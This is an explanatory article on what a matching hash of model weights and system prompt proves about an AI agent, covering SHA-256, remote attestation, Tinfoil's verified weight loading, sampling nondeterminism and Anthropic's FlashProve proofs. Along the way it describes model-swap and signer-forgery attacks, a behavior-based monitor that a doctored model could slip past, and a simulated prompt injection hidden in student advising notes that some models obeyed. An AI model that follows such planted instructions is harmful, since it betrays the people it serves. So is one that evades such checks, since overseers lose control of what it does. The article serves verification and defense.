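# What a matching weights-and-prompt hash does and does not tell about an AI agent's behavior

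## What the hash covers and what a match proves

An AI agent is software in which a large language model pursues a task over several steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. Companies let agents spend money and change records, so affected people and institutions, such as customers, banks and auditors, have reason to ask which agent they are dealing with. They can check using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the bytes of a file. The developer publishes the hashes of the model and its standing instructions, the running system reports the hashes of the files it loaded, and a checker compares the two sets. A match means the two sets are equal.

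In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) surveyed the tokens, certificates and signed profiles that agents use. They concluded that all of them authenticate a container, such as an account or a running process, and none authenticates the model and instructions inside it. A weights-and-prompt hash partly fills that gap, but a match shows only that the files are the right ones. It is easy to mistake that for proof that the agent will act as it did in testing, or that it is safe.

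### A refund agent and its parts

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent runs on a model, which consists of an architecture (the layout of the network) and weights (the billions of learned numbers in that network). The shop's developer has written a system prompt, a page of standing instructions that the model reads before anything the customer types. The instruction that matters most to the shop is to refund up to $100 if the item arrived damaged within the last 30 days, and to pass anything larger to a member of staff.

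The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, carries out tool calls (such as looking up an order or issuing a payment) and repeats these steps until the case closes. Sampling settings control how the system picks each next word from the candidates the model scores. Memory is text the agent stores in one session and reads back in another, such as "Customer 4417 has had two late parcels, be generous."

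Otsuka and colleagues treat the weights hash as the typical identifier of a model and the system prompt hash as the typical identifier of an agent. If a restaurant ran the shop's exact weights under a prompt about booking tables, it would have the same model but a different agent.

### How SHA-256 works

Most of these schemes use SHA-256, which the US standards institute NIST specifies in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). It takes a file of almost any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The algorithm pads the file, splits it into 512-bit blocks, and mixes each block in turn into a running 256-bit value using additions, rotations and bitwise operations. The value after the last block is the hash, also called the digest.

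Since the result of each block feeds into the next, a change anywhere in the file affects all the computation that follows. The sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a SHA-256 digest that begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, the digest begins ef537f25. On average about half of the 256 bits flip, whether the edit changed one bit of the file or all of them. Designers want this because, if similar files had similar digests, a forger could gradually reach a target digest by keeping every edit that brought the digest nearer to it.

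Two different files with the same digest must exist, because there are far more possible files than digests. The security of the hash rests on how hard such a pair is to find, and cryptographers separate two versions of the task. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, defines them as follows:

- Collision resistance: it is infeasible to find any two different inputs x and x′ with hash(x) = hash(x′). The forger may choose both.
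- Second-preimage resistance: given one particular x, it is infeasible to find a different x′ with hash(x′) = hash(x).

A strength of N bits means an attack needs about 2ᴺ operations. SHA-256 offers 128 bits of strength against collisions. A billion machines, each trying a trillion hashes a second, would need roughly eleven billion years to compute 2¹²⁸ hashes. The strength against second preimages depends slightly on file length. NIST's *Hash Functions* gives it as 256 − log₂(length in bits / 512), which is 250 bits for a 4-kilobyte system prompt and 225 bits for a 140-gigabyte weights file, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each.

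An outsider who wants to swap in a doctored model under the shop's published hash has to find a second preimage, because the shop has already fixed the target. A dishonest developer could instead try to build a clean file and a doctored one with the same hash, show the clean one to an auditor, publish the hash, and deploy the doctored one. Only collision resistance stops him, so the 128-bit figure is the relevant one when the publisher is under suspicion. This is also why the choice of algorithm matters. NIST puts the collision strength of the older SHA-1 below 80 bits and deprecated it in 2011.

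None of this is where the trouble with agent hashes lies. For practical purposes a checker can treat equal SHA-256 values as equal files.

A mismatch is much less informative than a match, because it shows only that at least one bit differs. Suppose someone at the shop deletes a stray space from the system prompt, and someone else raises the refund limit from $100 to $10,000. Each edit produces a digest unrelated to the published one, and neither digest shows whether the edit was trivial or ruinous. To learn how much changed, or whether it matters, somebody has to obtain both files and compare them. This takes a few minutes for a prompt, but even a full comparison of weights is of little help, because a list of altered numbers does not reveal how the model's replies will change.

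### Who takes the hash, and who vouches for it

To check a live system against a published hash, somebody has to hash the files the system is running, and the checker needs grounds for believing the reported result. Computer security has a settled vocabulary for this. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications, defines much of it.

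A measurement is a hash that trusted hardware or software takes of code or data as it loads. Measurements usually come in a chain. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in a machine's read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system kernel. Another link can measure an application, and a further one can measure a weights file, as the inference service Tinfoil does when its weights load. Each link is only as trustworthy as the links before it, and nothing measures the first link, so relying on it means trusting the manufacturer.

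An attestation is a signed report of those measurements that a remote party can check. The signing key often belongs to a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that isolates the code inside it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. The remote party verifies the signature, then reads the report.

A reference value is the hash that the checker expects to find. It must come from outside the system under test, normally from the developer or manufacturer ahead of time. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* shows the usual practice. NVIDIA publishes reference values for each software and firmware release, and includes only measurements that stay the same across machines and configurations. For agents, this means that nobody can publish in advance the expected hash of anything that changes from one customer to the next.

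Engineers also call reference hashes "known-good values", but whether a value is good depends on what someone did with the file before publishing its hash. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the security chips in most PCs, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. It adds that an opaque hash offers no protection if a state compels a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build, since the hash could then match a reference value for the wrong software.

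### What a match establishes

A match shows that the files the measurer hashed are bit-for-bit identical to the files behind the reference value, as far as the checker can trust whoever measured and signed.

The second half of that statement holds only under several conditions. Tsyrulnikov (2026) lists them in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft proposal for a signed receipt that covers a single call to a model and contains separate hashes of the weights, the request and the response. If the software that signs the receipt is malicious or badly configured, it can hash one model, answer with another, and still issue a well-formed receipt. If nobody has checked that the signing key belongs to the measured machine, an attacker can pair a receipt from one machine with another machine's attestation. A flaw in the TEE hardware invalidates every guarantee. In the July 2026 revision, Tsyrulnikov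 described a receipt as evidence, "not an appraisal verdict".

Even with all the conditions met, Tsyrulnikov claims only byte-level identity for the weights hash, and expressly not correctness, freedom from bias, or safety.

Current proposals provide less than a joint weights-and-prompt match. The AIR draft has no separate entry for the system prompt. If the shop's scaffold sends the prompt along with the customer's message, the request hash covers both together and changes with every message, so there is no fixed value to compare it against. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) defines a hash over weights and architecture, and mentions prompts and tools only as things that attestation could cover in future. Both documents are individual drafts, not IETF standards. But suppose the refund agent has both hashes, both match, and the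 measurer and signer are fully trustworthy. What could we then conclude about how the agent handles refunds?

### A run as a draw from a distribution

By a run, take everything the agent does on one case: each message it writes, each tool it calls, each payment it makes. A language model does not produce a single fixed continuation of a text. It gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. A whole run is a long chain of such picks, so it is a draw from a probability distribution:

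P(run | W, s, c, m, x, t)

The vertical bar means "given". Everything to the right of it shapes the distribution.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund agent | Does the match fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | weights | the model's learned numbers | yes |
| s | system prompt | the $100 rule and the rest of the page | yes |
| c | sampling and serving configuration | temperature, serving software, scaffold | no |
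| m | memory | the note about customer 4417 | no |
| x | inputs | the customer's messages and photographs | no |
| t | tool results | what the order lookup returns | no |

The formula simplifies tool results, which arrive during the run and depend on which tools the agent has called so far. Here, t stands for the results returned in that particular case.

Temperature, one of the sampling settings in c, can substantially change an agent's behavior without changing either hash. The probability of a token is usually proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. If the agent is choosing between only two continuations, "approve" with a score of 2 and "escalate" with a score of 1, it escalates in about 27% of cases at T = 1, 12% at T = 0.5, and 38% at T = 2. The weights and prompt are the same at all three settings, so both hashes match, but the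 shop's staff would receive about three times as many cases at T = 2 as at T = 0.5.

Memory and tool results can determine what the agent does, not just make an action more or less likely. With the note about customer 4417 in its context, the agent may approve a claim it would otherwise have questioned. If the order lookup returns the wrong delivery date, an agent that follows its prompt exactly will refund an item that arrived four months ago.

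A match identifies the family of distributions that this W and s can produce, one for each combination of the other four terms. It does not show which of those distributions applies at a given time. When a refund goes wrong, a sound match rules out a swapped model and an edited prompt, so the investigator can focus on the other four terms.

The same notation gives the quantity that the shop cares about, the rate of bad refunds. Let D be the mix of configurations, memories, inputs and tool results that the agent meets in service. The rate is then the average over D:

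R = Σ D(c, m, x, t) · P(bad refund | W, s, c, m, x, t)

The hash constrains the second factor but not D. Two shops with identical hashes can have very different values of R because one attracts more fraudsters. A test before launch estimates R under the testers' D, which may differ from the live one.

### Three claims that a match can seem to support

People draw three different claims from a match, and each needs its own evidence.

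"Same files" is the claim about bytes. A hash comparison settles it, subject to the trust conditions above.

"Same behavior" means that the agent in front of the customer responds to a given situation with the same probabilities as the agent the developer tested. That requires c and m to match as well as W and s, or to differ only in ways that don't affect those probabilities. Even then, single runs can diverge, because only the probabilities are the same. Otsuka and colleagues argue, partly because of sampling, that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

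Whether an agent's behavior is acceptable depends on an outside standard, such as the refund policy, the law, or someone's threshold for R. Comparing two copies of a file cannot supply that standard. Showing that the behavior is acceptable requires at least an evaluation, meaning a test with a stated procedure and result, and a way to tie that result to the hashed files. A scheme called Attestable Audits is meant to provide that link.

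An agent can fail the hash check and still behave well, or pass it and behave badly. If someone saves the shop's weights again in a different file layout, the copy can behave just as before but won't match. If a developer closes a loophole in the refund rule, the agent improves but also fails the match. The original files still match when the agent's memory contains a false note that customer 4417 has already sent photographs of the damage, and the agent may then pay out the $100.

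## Tinfoil: an inference service that proves which weights it loads

The refund shop would probably rent its model from an inference service, a company that hosts models on its own GPUs and answers requests over the internet. The shop asks for a model by name and never sees the model's files. To save computing resources, a busy service might serve a quantized copy, which needs less memory because it stores each weight at lower precision, or limit how much text the model can take in at once. A careless configuration can cause the same changes. Tinfoil (2026), a service that runs open-weight models inside trusted execution environments, built its system so that customers can rule out such changes.

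### Why a launch measurement misses the weights

Tinfoil runs each model in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator of the host computer can't read or alter it. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the firmware and the operating system kernel and signs the result, called the launch measurement. This measurement doesn't cover the weights, which take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes on a disk, because the inference server (the program that runs the model and answers requests) reads them only after the machine has booted. The launch measurement alone would therefore be the same whether the disk held the full model, a quantized copy or a different model.

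Building the weights into the machine's image would fix this, but each model would then need its own image, and Tinfoil wanted one image to serve many models. Another option is to sign the model files, but a signature only shows that the files were genuine when somebody verified it. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, could change the disk after that check but before the server reads the files.

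At launch, Tinfoil instead has the processor measure the required hash of the weights and the code that blocks weights with any other hash. The signed report therefore covers the weights before the machine loads them.

### From a published model to a root hash

A tool called Modelwrap prepares the weights from a repository on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish open-weight models. Since a repository can change, Modelwrap takes a commit, an identifier for one exact state of it. Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives a worked example with a commit of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk volume.

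Modelwrap then builds a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that ends in a single value. The tree makes it possible to check part of the volume without reading all of it, as a single hash of the whole file would require. Modelwrap divides the Gemma volume's 62,578,683,904 bytes into 15,277,999 blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block with SHA-256. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fill a new 4,096-byte block, which Modelwrap also hashes. The first level of the tree has 119,360 blocks, the next has 933, then 8, then 1. The hash of that last block is the root hash, and for this commit it begins 0900ca6b.

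Changing one bit of one weight changes the hash of its block and a hash at every level above it, including the root. Checking a block against the root takes five hash computations, one for the block and one for each level above it. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the volume.

Anyone can download the same commit, run Modelwrap and check whether they get the same root hash. This only works if the packing is exactly reproducible, because a different version of the filesystem tool could arrange the same files differently and change the root. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) therefore fixes the version of every tool. It also mixes a value derived from the model's name and commit into the hashes, so identical weights under another repository name would have a different root. The root hash identifies a particular package of the weights and can't be compared with an ordinary SHA-256 digest of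 the weights file.

A company with proprietary weights can publish the root hash and keep the weights private. Its customers can then confirm that they get the same model every time, though they can't find out which model it is.

### One connection, step by step

Before anything runs, Tinfoil writes the root hash into a configuration file, along with the version of the machine image, the digest of the container that holds the inference server, and the command that starts the server. It puts this file in a public GitHub repository. An automated workflow on GitHub works out the measurements that a machine with this configuration ought to report, signs them, and enters them in Sigstore, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. These are the reference values. Tinfoil describes what follows:

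1. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's command line, a short list of start-up parameters. One of the parameters is the SHA-256 hash of the configuration file.
2. The boot software hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with that parameter.
3. A component of the Linux kernel called dm-verity opens the weights volume, using the root hash from the configuration file.
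4. The inference server loads the weights. For every block it reads, dm-verity computes the hash and follows the tree up to the root. If the hashes disagree, the server gets a read error and no data.
5. The customer's software requests the attestation and verifies its signature back to the chip maker's root certificate. It fetches the reference values from the log and compares them with the attestation.
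6. It also checks that the key securing the connection is the one named in the attestation. Otherwise an intermediary could show the customer a genuine attestation and answer the requests itself.

The processor's signature covers the command line, which determines the configuration file, which in turn determines the root hash, so the processor never hashes the weights itself. Android phones have used dm-verity similarly since 2013 to protect their system software. The inference server needs no changes because the kernel does the check.

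Tinfoil's shared service places a router between the customer and the machine running the model. The customer's software verifies the attestation of the router, which runs in its own trusted execution environment, and the router verifies the model machine's attestation before forwarding anything. The router's code includes a fixed list of which GitHub repository belongs to which model, so Tinfoil can't attach a model's name to another repository without changing the router's measurement. However, the customer still relies on the router to check the model machine properly.

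Verification slows almost only start-up. Tinfoil found that loading the weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer with verification. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no more checking and the model runs at full speed.

### What the customer gains

Suppose someone at Tinfoil wanted to serve the refund shop a quantized copy under the old name. If they replaced the files on the disk, dm-verity would detect the wrong hashes and the server would fail to load them. If they also put the new root hash in the configuration file, the launch measurement would no longer match the log, and the router would stop sending requests to that machine.

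They could also leave the files alone and have vLLM, the inference server in Tinfoil's example, reduce the precision while loading them. The root hash would still match, but this change would also show up in the measurement, because the instruction would have to appear in the server's start command, which is in the configuration file. A shorter context window set in that command would show up too.

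Tinfoil could switch to quantized weights by publishing a new release whose configuration names them. The router compares each machine with the latest release in the model's repository, so the automatic check would pass. The substitution would be on the public record, but a customer would have to look there to notice it. A shop that tested its agent in March and wants the same weights in September should therefore keep its own record of the root hash or set its software to accept only one release. Some of Tinfoil's tools offer the second option as a beta feature.

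This is still much more than an ordinary inference service provides. It rules out silent substitution, whether malicious or accidental, so any substitution would have to be public. This description comes from Tinfoil, but the security-critical code is open. The log alone shows only which program GitHub built, so Tinfoil also makes its machine image reproducible. An auditor can rebuild the image to check that it matches the published source.

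In the earlier notation, the shop has a sound match for W, the weights, and for the serving software within c. It doesn't have one for s, the system prompt, because an ordinary customer sends the prompt with each request. The shop could get one by renting a container from Tinfoil and putting its scaffold and prompt in the container image, since the configuration file identifies each image by its digest.

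### What can change after the check

The attestation does not cover sampling settings, the customer's messages or tool results, because these usually arrive with the request. It also does not show that these weights produced any particular reply. Cryptographic proofs of individual replies are a different technique.

Another gap is that the measurement leaves out the contents of the encrypted, writable disk that Tinfoil customers can attach to their own containers. Encryption stops the host from reading or forging the data, but the host can still replace the disk with an older copy. If the refund agent kept its memory there, it could start up with last month's notes and no record of the refunds it has paid since, even though its weights and prompt would still match.

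The weights can still change after they are read from disk. dm-verity checks only disk reads, so it would not detect a hardware fault that later altered a weight in GPU memory. The boot process confirms that each GPU is in confidential mode, which limits what the host can do to it. The router repeats its attestation check from time to time, but that check covers the same launch measurement, and no part of the system rehashes the weights in GPU memory.

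Finally, this all depends on a signing key inside the processor. An attacker who stole the key could sign a report containing whatever measurements the customer expects, and the signature would be as valid as any other. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* makes this point about a related product, which releases encrypted weights only to attested machines. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind, so the customer has to trust both the chip maker and that nobody has opened up the particular chip that signed the report.

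### A registered hash is only a record

In many schemes for identifying agents, a developer computes a hash of the model once and enters it in a registry, but nobody measures the model that actually runs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme for agents that trade or move money. Each agent's blockchain entry includes a hash of its weights, its public key and its owner's name.

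The paper considers an attacker who replaces the registered weights w\* with other weights w′ while the agent is running. The hash of w′ is different, but the blockchain still shows the hash of w\*, because nothing connects the entry to the machine running the agent. Outsiders can't recompute the hash either, because the owner keeps the weights secret after deployment. The paper acknowledges that the registered hash can't be verified on a live agent.

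They rely on the agent's behavior to detect the swap. The system records measures such as response time and refusal rate, and raises an alarm when one strays too far from its baseline. In their worked example, a trading bot normally responds in 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. The owner gets an alert when the bot begins to take 280 milliseconds, but would not have gotten one at 230.

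Ramil and colleagues prove that the system detects any swap that pushes a monitored measure past its tolerance, but this is close to restating how the alarm works. Whether real swaps push a measure that far is a harder question, which they call open and empirical. A doctored refund model of the same size might respond just as fast and refuse just as often, yet approve every claim from one accomplice. A congested network can also slow responses, so the alarm will sometimes sound when the weights are correct.

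A registered hash is still useful. It needs no special hardware, which is why the authors left trusted execution environments out of their design, and it gives a checker a reference value that nobody can later change unnoticed. But it doesn't provide a measured value to compare with that reference. Tinfoil also keeps its reference values in a public log, but its processor and dm-verity supply the measured values. The paper is a preprint that offers proofs and an example, but no working system.

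### The same check in proposals for agents

Tinfoil attests a model service. Two recent documents propose applying the same check to agents, so that a bank or another company's agent could verify the refund agent before dealing with it.

The draft EAT profile by Messous and colleagues sets out a standard format for the attestation an agent would present. It has one field for a hash of the model's weights and architecture, another for a hash of its computational graph (the sequence of operations the network performs), and a third for a hash of the agent's input policy (the rules on what data it may take in while running). In the draft's design, the hardware measures the trusted execution environment, which then measures the model, so the agent doesn't measure its own weights, but the draft recommends this hardware backing only "where available".

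The draft advises hashing the model file and not the numbers in memory, so, like Tinfoil, it can't detect changes to the weights after loading. The gap is larger for agents that use a closed model through a provider's interface, because they don't have the weights to hash. Their attestation should instead give the model's identifier, a registered name that the checker matches against a statement from the provider. This individual draft still leaves out prompts and tools, and its February 2026 version was set to expire on 27 August 2026.

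Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, check the prompt as well as the model. They simulated a federation of organizations whose agents handle student records and ask one another for information. Before an agent's model runs, a checkpoint compares the model, one tool (web search) and the SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and rejects the request if any differs. They staged attacks on agents built on five different models, usually with 75 trials per attack, and had a panel of language models judge whether each attack was stopped. The table gives the share of attacks stopped just before and just after they added this checkpoint to their other defenses.

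| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the web-search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone hides instructions in the data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The three figures of 100% are less impressive than they look, because the checkpoint tests whether two values are equal and the simulation sets both. It was bound to succeed if the code had no bugs. The 0% is more informative, because the substitute model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work it was given and nothing in its behavior revealed the swap. A system that reacts only when behavior drifts, like the one Ramil and colleagues propose, could easily miss such a replacement.

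The last row shows the limit of a prompt hash. That attack hid instructions in a student's advising notes and left the agent's approved model and prompt unchanged, so the check passed every time. Whether the agent obeyed the instructions depended on the model. Two of the five models never resisted, and another resisted in 93% of trials.

The simulation's checkpoint also measures less than its description might suggest. Models such as GPT-4o-mini run on their makers' servers, so the checkpoint can't have hashed their weights. The checkpoint recognises the tool by its module and function name, so an attacker who rewrote the function but kept its name would presumably get through. It runs once, when a request enters the federation, and doesn't check the agents that the request reaches later. It also doesn't measure the program files, the container or the host.

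The work is a preprint, and its results come from a simulation in which all the organizations shared a single process. Nguyen and Husain have separately released a software package for real deployments. With it, the calling agent's host reports the current model, tools and prompt hash to the organization that receives the request. An attacker who controls that host can make it report the approved values whatever it is running.

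## One model and one prompt, many replies: the temperature-zero test and FlashProve

A load-time check like Tinfoil's verifies which weights a machine loaded, but it doesn't verify any particular reply. Even if the refund shop's agent has the right weights and system prompt, and the measurer is honest, the same customer message sent twice can get two different replies. The serving software normally picks each token at random. Even with that randomness switched off, the scores used to pick each token can vary slightly with how busy the server is.

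### How the software picks a token

A customer wants $400 back for a broken lamp. The shop requires a staff member to decide any refund above $100. Suppose the model then scores three possible continuations, giving 3 to passing the case to staff, 1 to asking for another photograph, and 0 to paying the $400. A real model scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and an action usually takes several tokens, but three options are enough to show the arithmetic.

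As in the earlier two-option example, each probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Dividing by the total gives the probability itself:

P(option i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the payment's probability is 1/23.80, or 4.2%. At T = 0.5 the scores in effect double to 6, 2 and 0, which widens the gap between the leading option and the others, and the payment's probability drops to 0.2%. At T = 2 the scores in effect halve, and the probability rises to 14%.

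| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to staff (score 3) | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| Ask for a photograph (score 1) | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Pay the $400 (score 0) | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% | 0% |
| At least one payment in 100 such cases | 22% | 99% | over 99.9% | 0% |

The last column adds another common setting, top-p. The software ranks the options by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked options whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. At T = 1 the first two options add up to 95.8%, so a top-p of 0.95 removes the payment, but a top-p of 0.96 would leave it at 4.2%. At T = 2 the first two options add up to 86%, so a top-p of 0.95 would leave the payment at 14%.

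The bottom row uses 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the unrounded probability of a payment and n = 100 is the number of independent draws. A developer who tried the lamp case 100 times at T = 0.5 would have a 78% chance of never seeing the agent pay. If an operator later raised the temperature to 1, the weights and prompt hashes would still match, but the shop would almost certainly make at least one such payment in the next 100 cases.

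The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, but fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same reply. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, explains that the seed controls only the random draws, while the probabilities the software draws from can vary from one request to the next.

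### Eighty replies at temperature zero

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T. When the temperature is set to zero, serving software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. In the lamp case, the agent would always pass the claim to staff. Without random draws, the same model and prompt should always produce the same reply.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to an open-weight Qwen3 model and got 80 different replies (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). When they replaced some of the routines that do the model's arithmetic and repeated the test, all 1,000 replies were identical. The weights and the prompt were the same in both tests, so the variation came from the serving software.

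The underlying cause is rounding. A computer stores a floating-point number with a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when the computer adds it to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A model computes its scores from many sums, many of them with thousands of terms, so adding the terms in a different order can give slightly different scores.

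Horace He and colleagues found that when a model computes its scores, the order of addition rarely depends on which of the GPU's thousands of parallel calculations finish first. Engineers used to blame that unpredictable timing for the varying totals. The GPU routines involved, called kernels, mostly add in a fixed order for an input of a given shape, so running exactly the same work twice would give results that agree to the last bit.

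To use the GPU efficiently, a busy server groups requests from different customers into a batch and processes them together, so it almost never runs exactly the same work twice. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects where a kernel splits long sums into blocks. With only a few requests, for example, a kernel may spread one sum across several processor cores to keep them all busy, then add up the partial totals. With many requests, it can give each core a whole sum, so it adds the same numbers in a different order.

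So other users' traffic slightly affects the replies of the shop's agent. The load on the server is part of c, the serving configuration. Nobody can publish a reference value for that load, because nobody knows in advance who else will be using the service.

The influence matters only when two tokens have almost the same score. In the lamp case, the leading option is two points ahead, far more than rounding normally shifts a score, so the agent would pass the claim to staff however busy the server was. But a reply of several hundred tokens involves several hundred picks, and some are close. If "Sorry" scores 14.031 and "Unfortunately" scores 14.030, a change in the last few bits can reverse their order. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the reply can differ too.

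The 80 different texts include any that differ by only a harmless synonym, so the count doesn't measure how often the replies disagreed about anything important. But even a small difference in wording can matter for an agent, because it might change the search terms the agent sends to a tool or the note it leaves in its memory for next time.

### What it costs to get one reply

The routines that He and colleagues substituted, called batch-invariant kernels, add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are slower because they can't rearrange the work to suit the load. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% for the original version, which it says ran on the small model Qwen3-8B. The team behind SGLang, a widely used inference server, reduced the slowdown to about 34% by combining the kernels with other optimizations.

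Engineers have since looked for methods that slow the server less. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that one customer's request for a reproducible reply can slow down everyone else, because the server must run the whole batch through the slower kernels. In its test, one such request cut the server's output by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. The paper proposes generating tokens at full speed, checking them afterwards with a computation that always runs the same way, and going back to redo any that differ. The overhead then depends roughly on how much of the traffic needs to be reproducible. The refund shop could request reproducible replies only when its agent is about to pay a refund.

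*CoRun* (2026) observes that most ordinary kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch if the batch shape stays constant. Its scheduler therefore pads every batch to the same shape, which lets the server keep its fast kernels. Only a few operations need special handling.

Like batching, prefix caching can change a model's answers. When many requests begin with the same text, a server can store its intermediate results for that opening and reuse them. It then processes fewer tokens at once, and the kernels may split their sums differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment that sent requests one at a time at temperature zero, so other customers' requests couldn't affect the answers. Some answers still changed because of prefix caching, and quantization made the differences larger.

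The refund agent is well suited to prefix caching because every request it sends begins with the same page of instructions. The first customer of the day might get an answer computed from scratch, and the second an answer computed from the cache. SGLang has a deterministic mode, but operators have to switch it on, and it supports prefix caching on only two of SGLang's three attention backends (alternative sets of routines for one of the model's main operations). The team measured the 34% slowdown with the cache turned off, so an operator who has to give up caching to get reproducible replies would lose more speed than that.

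*Same Request, Different Answer* also cites an earlier study in which changing only the inference software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. That was the largest shift the study found, not a typical one. Still, it means that two services with the same weights hash can differ in more than wording and get noticeably different results on the same test.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and regards the variation between replies as valuable in itself. The lamp case gives one reason to take this view seriously. A developer who tests only at temperature zero will see the agent pass the claim to staff every time, and won't learn that the same agent, if deployed at T = 1, would pay the claim in 4.2% of cases.

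### FlashProve: a proof for each reply

Even with batch-invariant kernels, the shop would have to take the provider's word that a reply came from the model it had paid for. To check, it would have to run the model again itself, which it can't do if the weights are secret. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released FlashProve, a research prototype that addresses this problem. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), customers today can't tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money, or whether an attacker has altered the text on its way to them, and the quality of a reply is an unreliable guide.

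FlashProve works in four steps:

1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, this is a short value that binds the provider to one exact set of weights without revealing them.
2. The model answers the customer's request.
3. The provider's GPU goes through the prompt and the reply again and produces a proof that the committed weights lead from one to the other.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. It needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

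The proof is a zkSNARK, a cryptographic proof that is short, quick to check and reveals nothing about the secret data behind it. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes it as an interactive oracle proof that hash functions turn into an ordinary file. In such a proof, the prover encodes the computation's intermediate results redundantly, so that a mistake in one place affects a large share of the entries. The checker opens a few entries at random and tests whether they are consistent. If the computation was wrong, some will almost certainly conflict.

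Such proofs typically use hash functions in two ways. A Merkle tree, the structure that Tinfoil uses for its weights volume, fixes all the entries before anyone knows which ones the checker will open. Another hash, of the prover's output, supplies the random choices, so the customer doesn't have to be online while the provider builds the proof. Unlike Tinfoil's customers, the customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker, because the proof doesn't depend on a signing key inside a processor.

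This kind of proof covers an exact computation, so it is poorly suited to floating-point arithmetic whose results depend on the batch. FlashProve therefore uses an integer version of the model. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the numbers stay within range, so the batch size no longer affects the result. FlashProve also requires deterministic decoding, which removes the random draws. Under these conditions, the committed weights and the input determine a single reply.

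The input includes everything the model reads in that call: the system prompt, the customer's message, and any memory or tool results the scaffold has added. A proof therefore establishes much more about a single call than a weights-and-prompt hash does. But checking the proof requires the whole input. A customer of the refund shop doesn't normally see the shop's system prompt, so the checker would more likely be the shop itself or an auditor.

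### What the test on Llama 4 Maverick showed

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover has to process only these active parameters, and it loads the weights one layer at a time from the host computer's memory, so a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough. The table gives the main results, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

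| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Commitment the customer downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | about 110 tokens a second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | about 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | about 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

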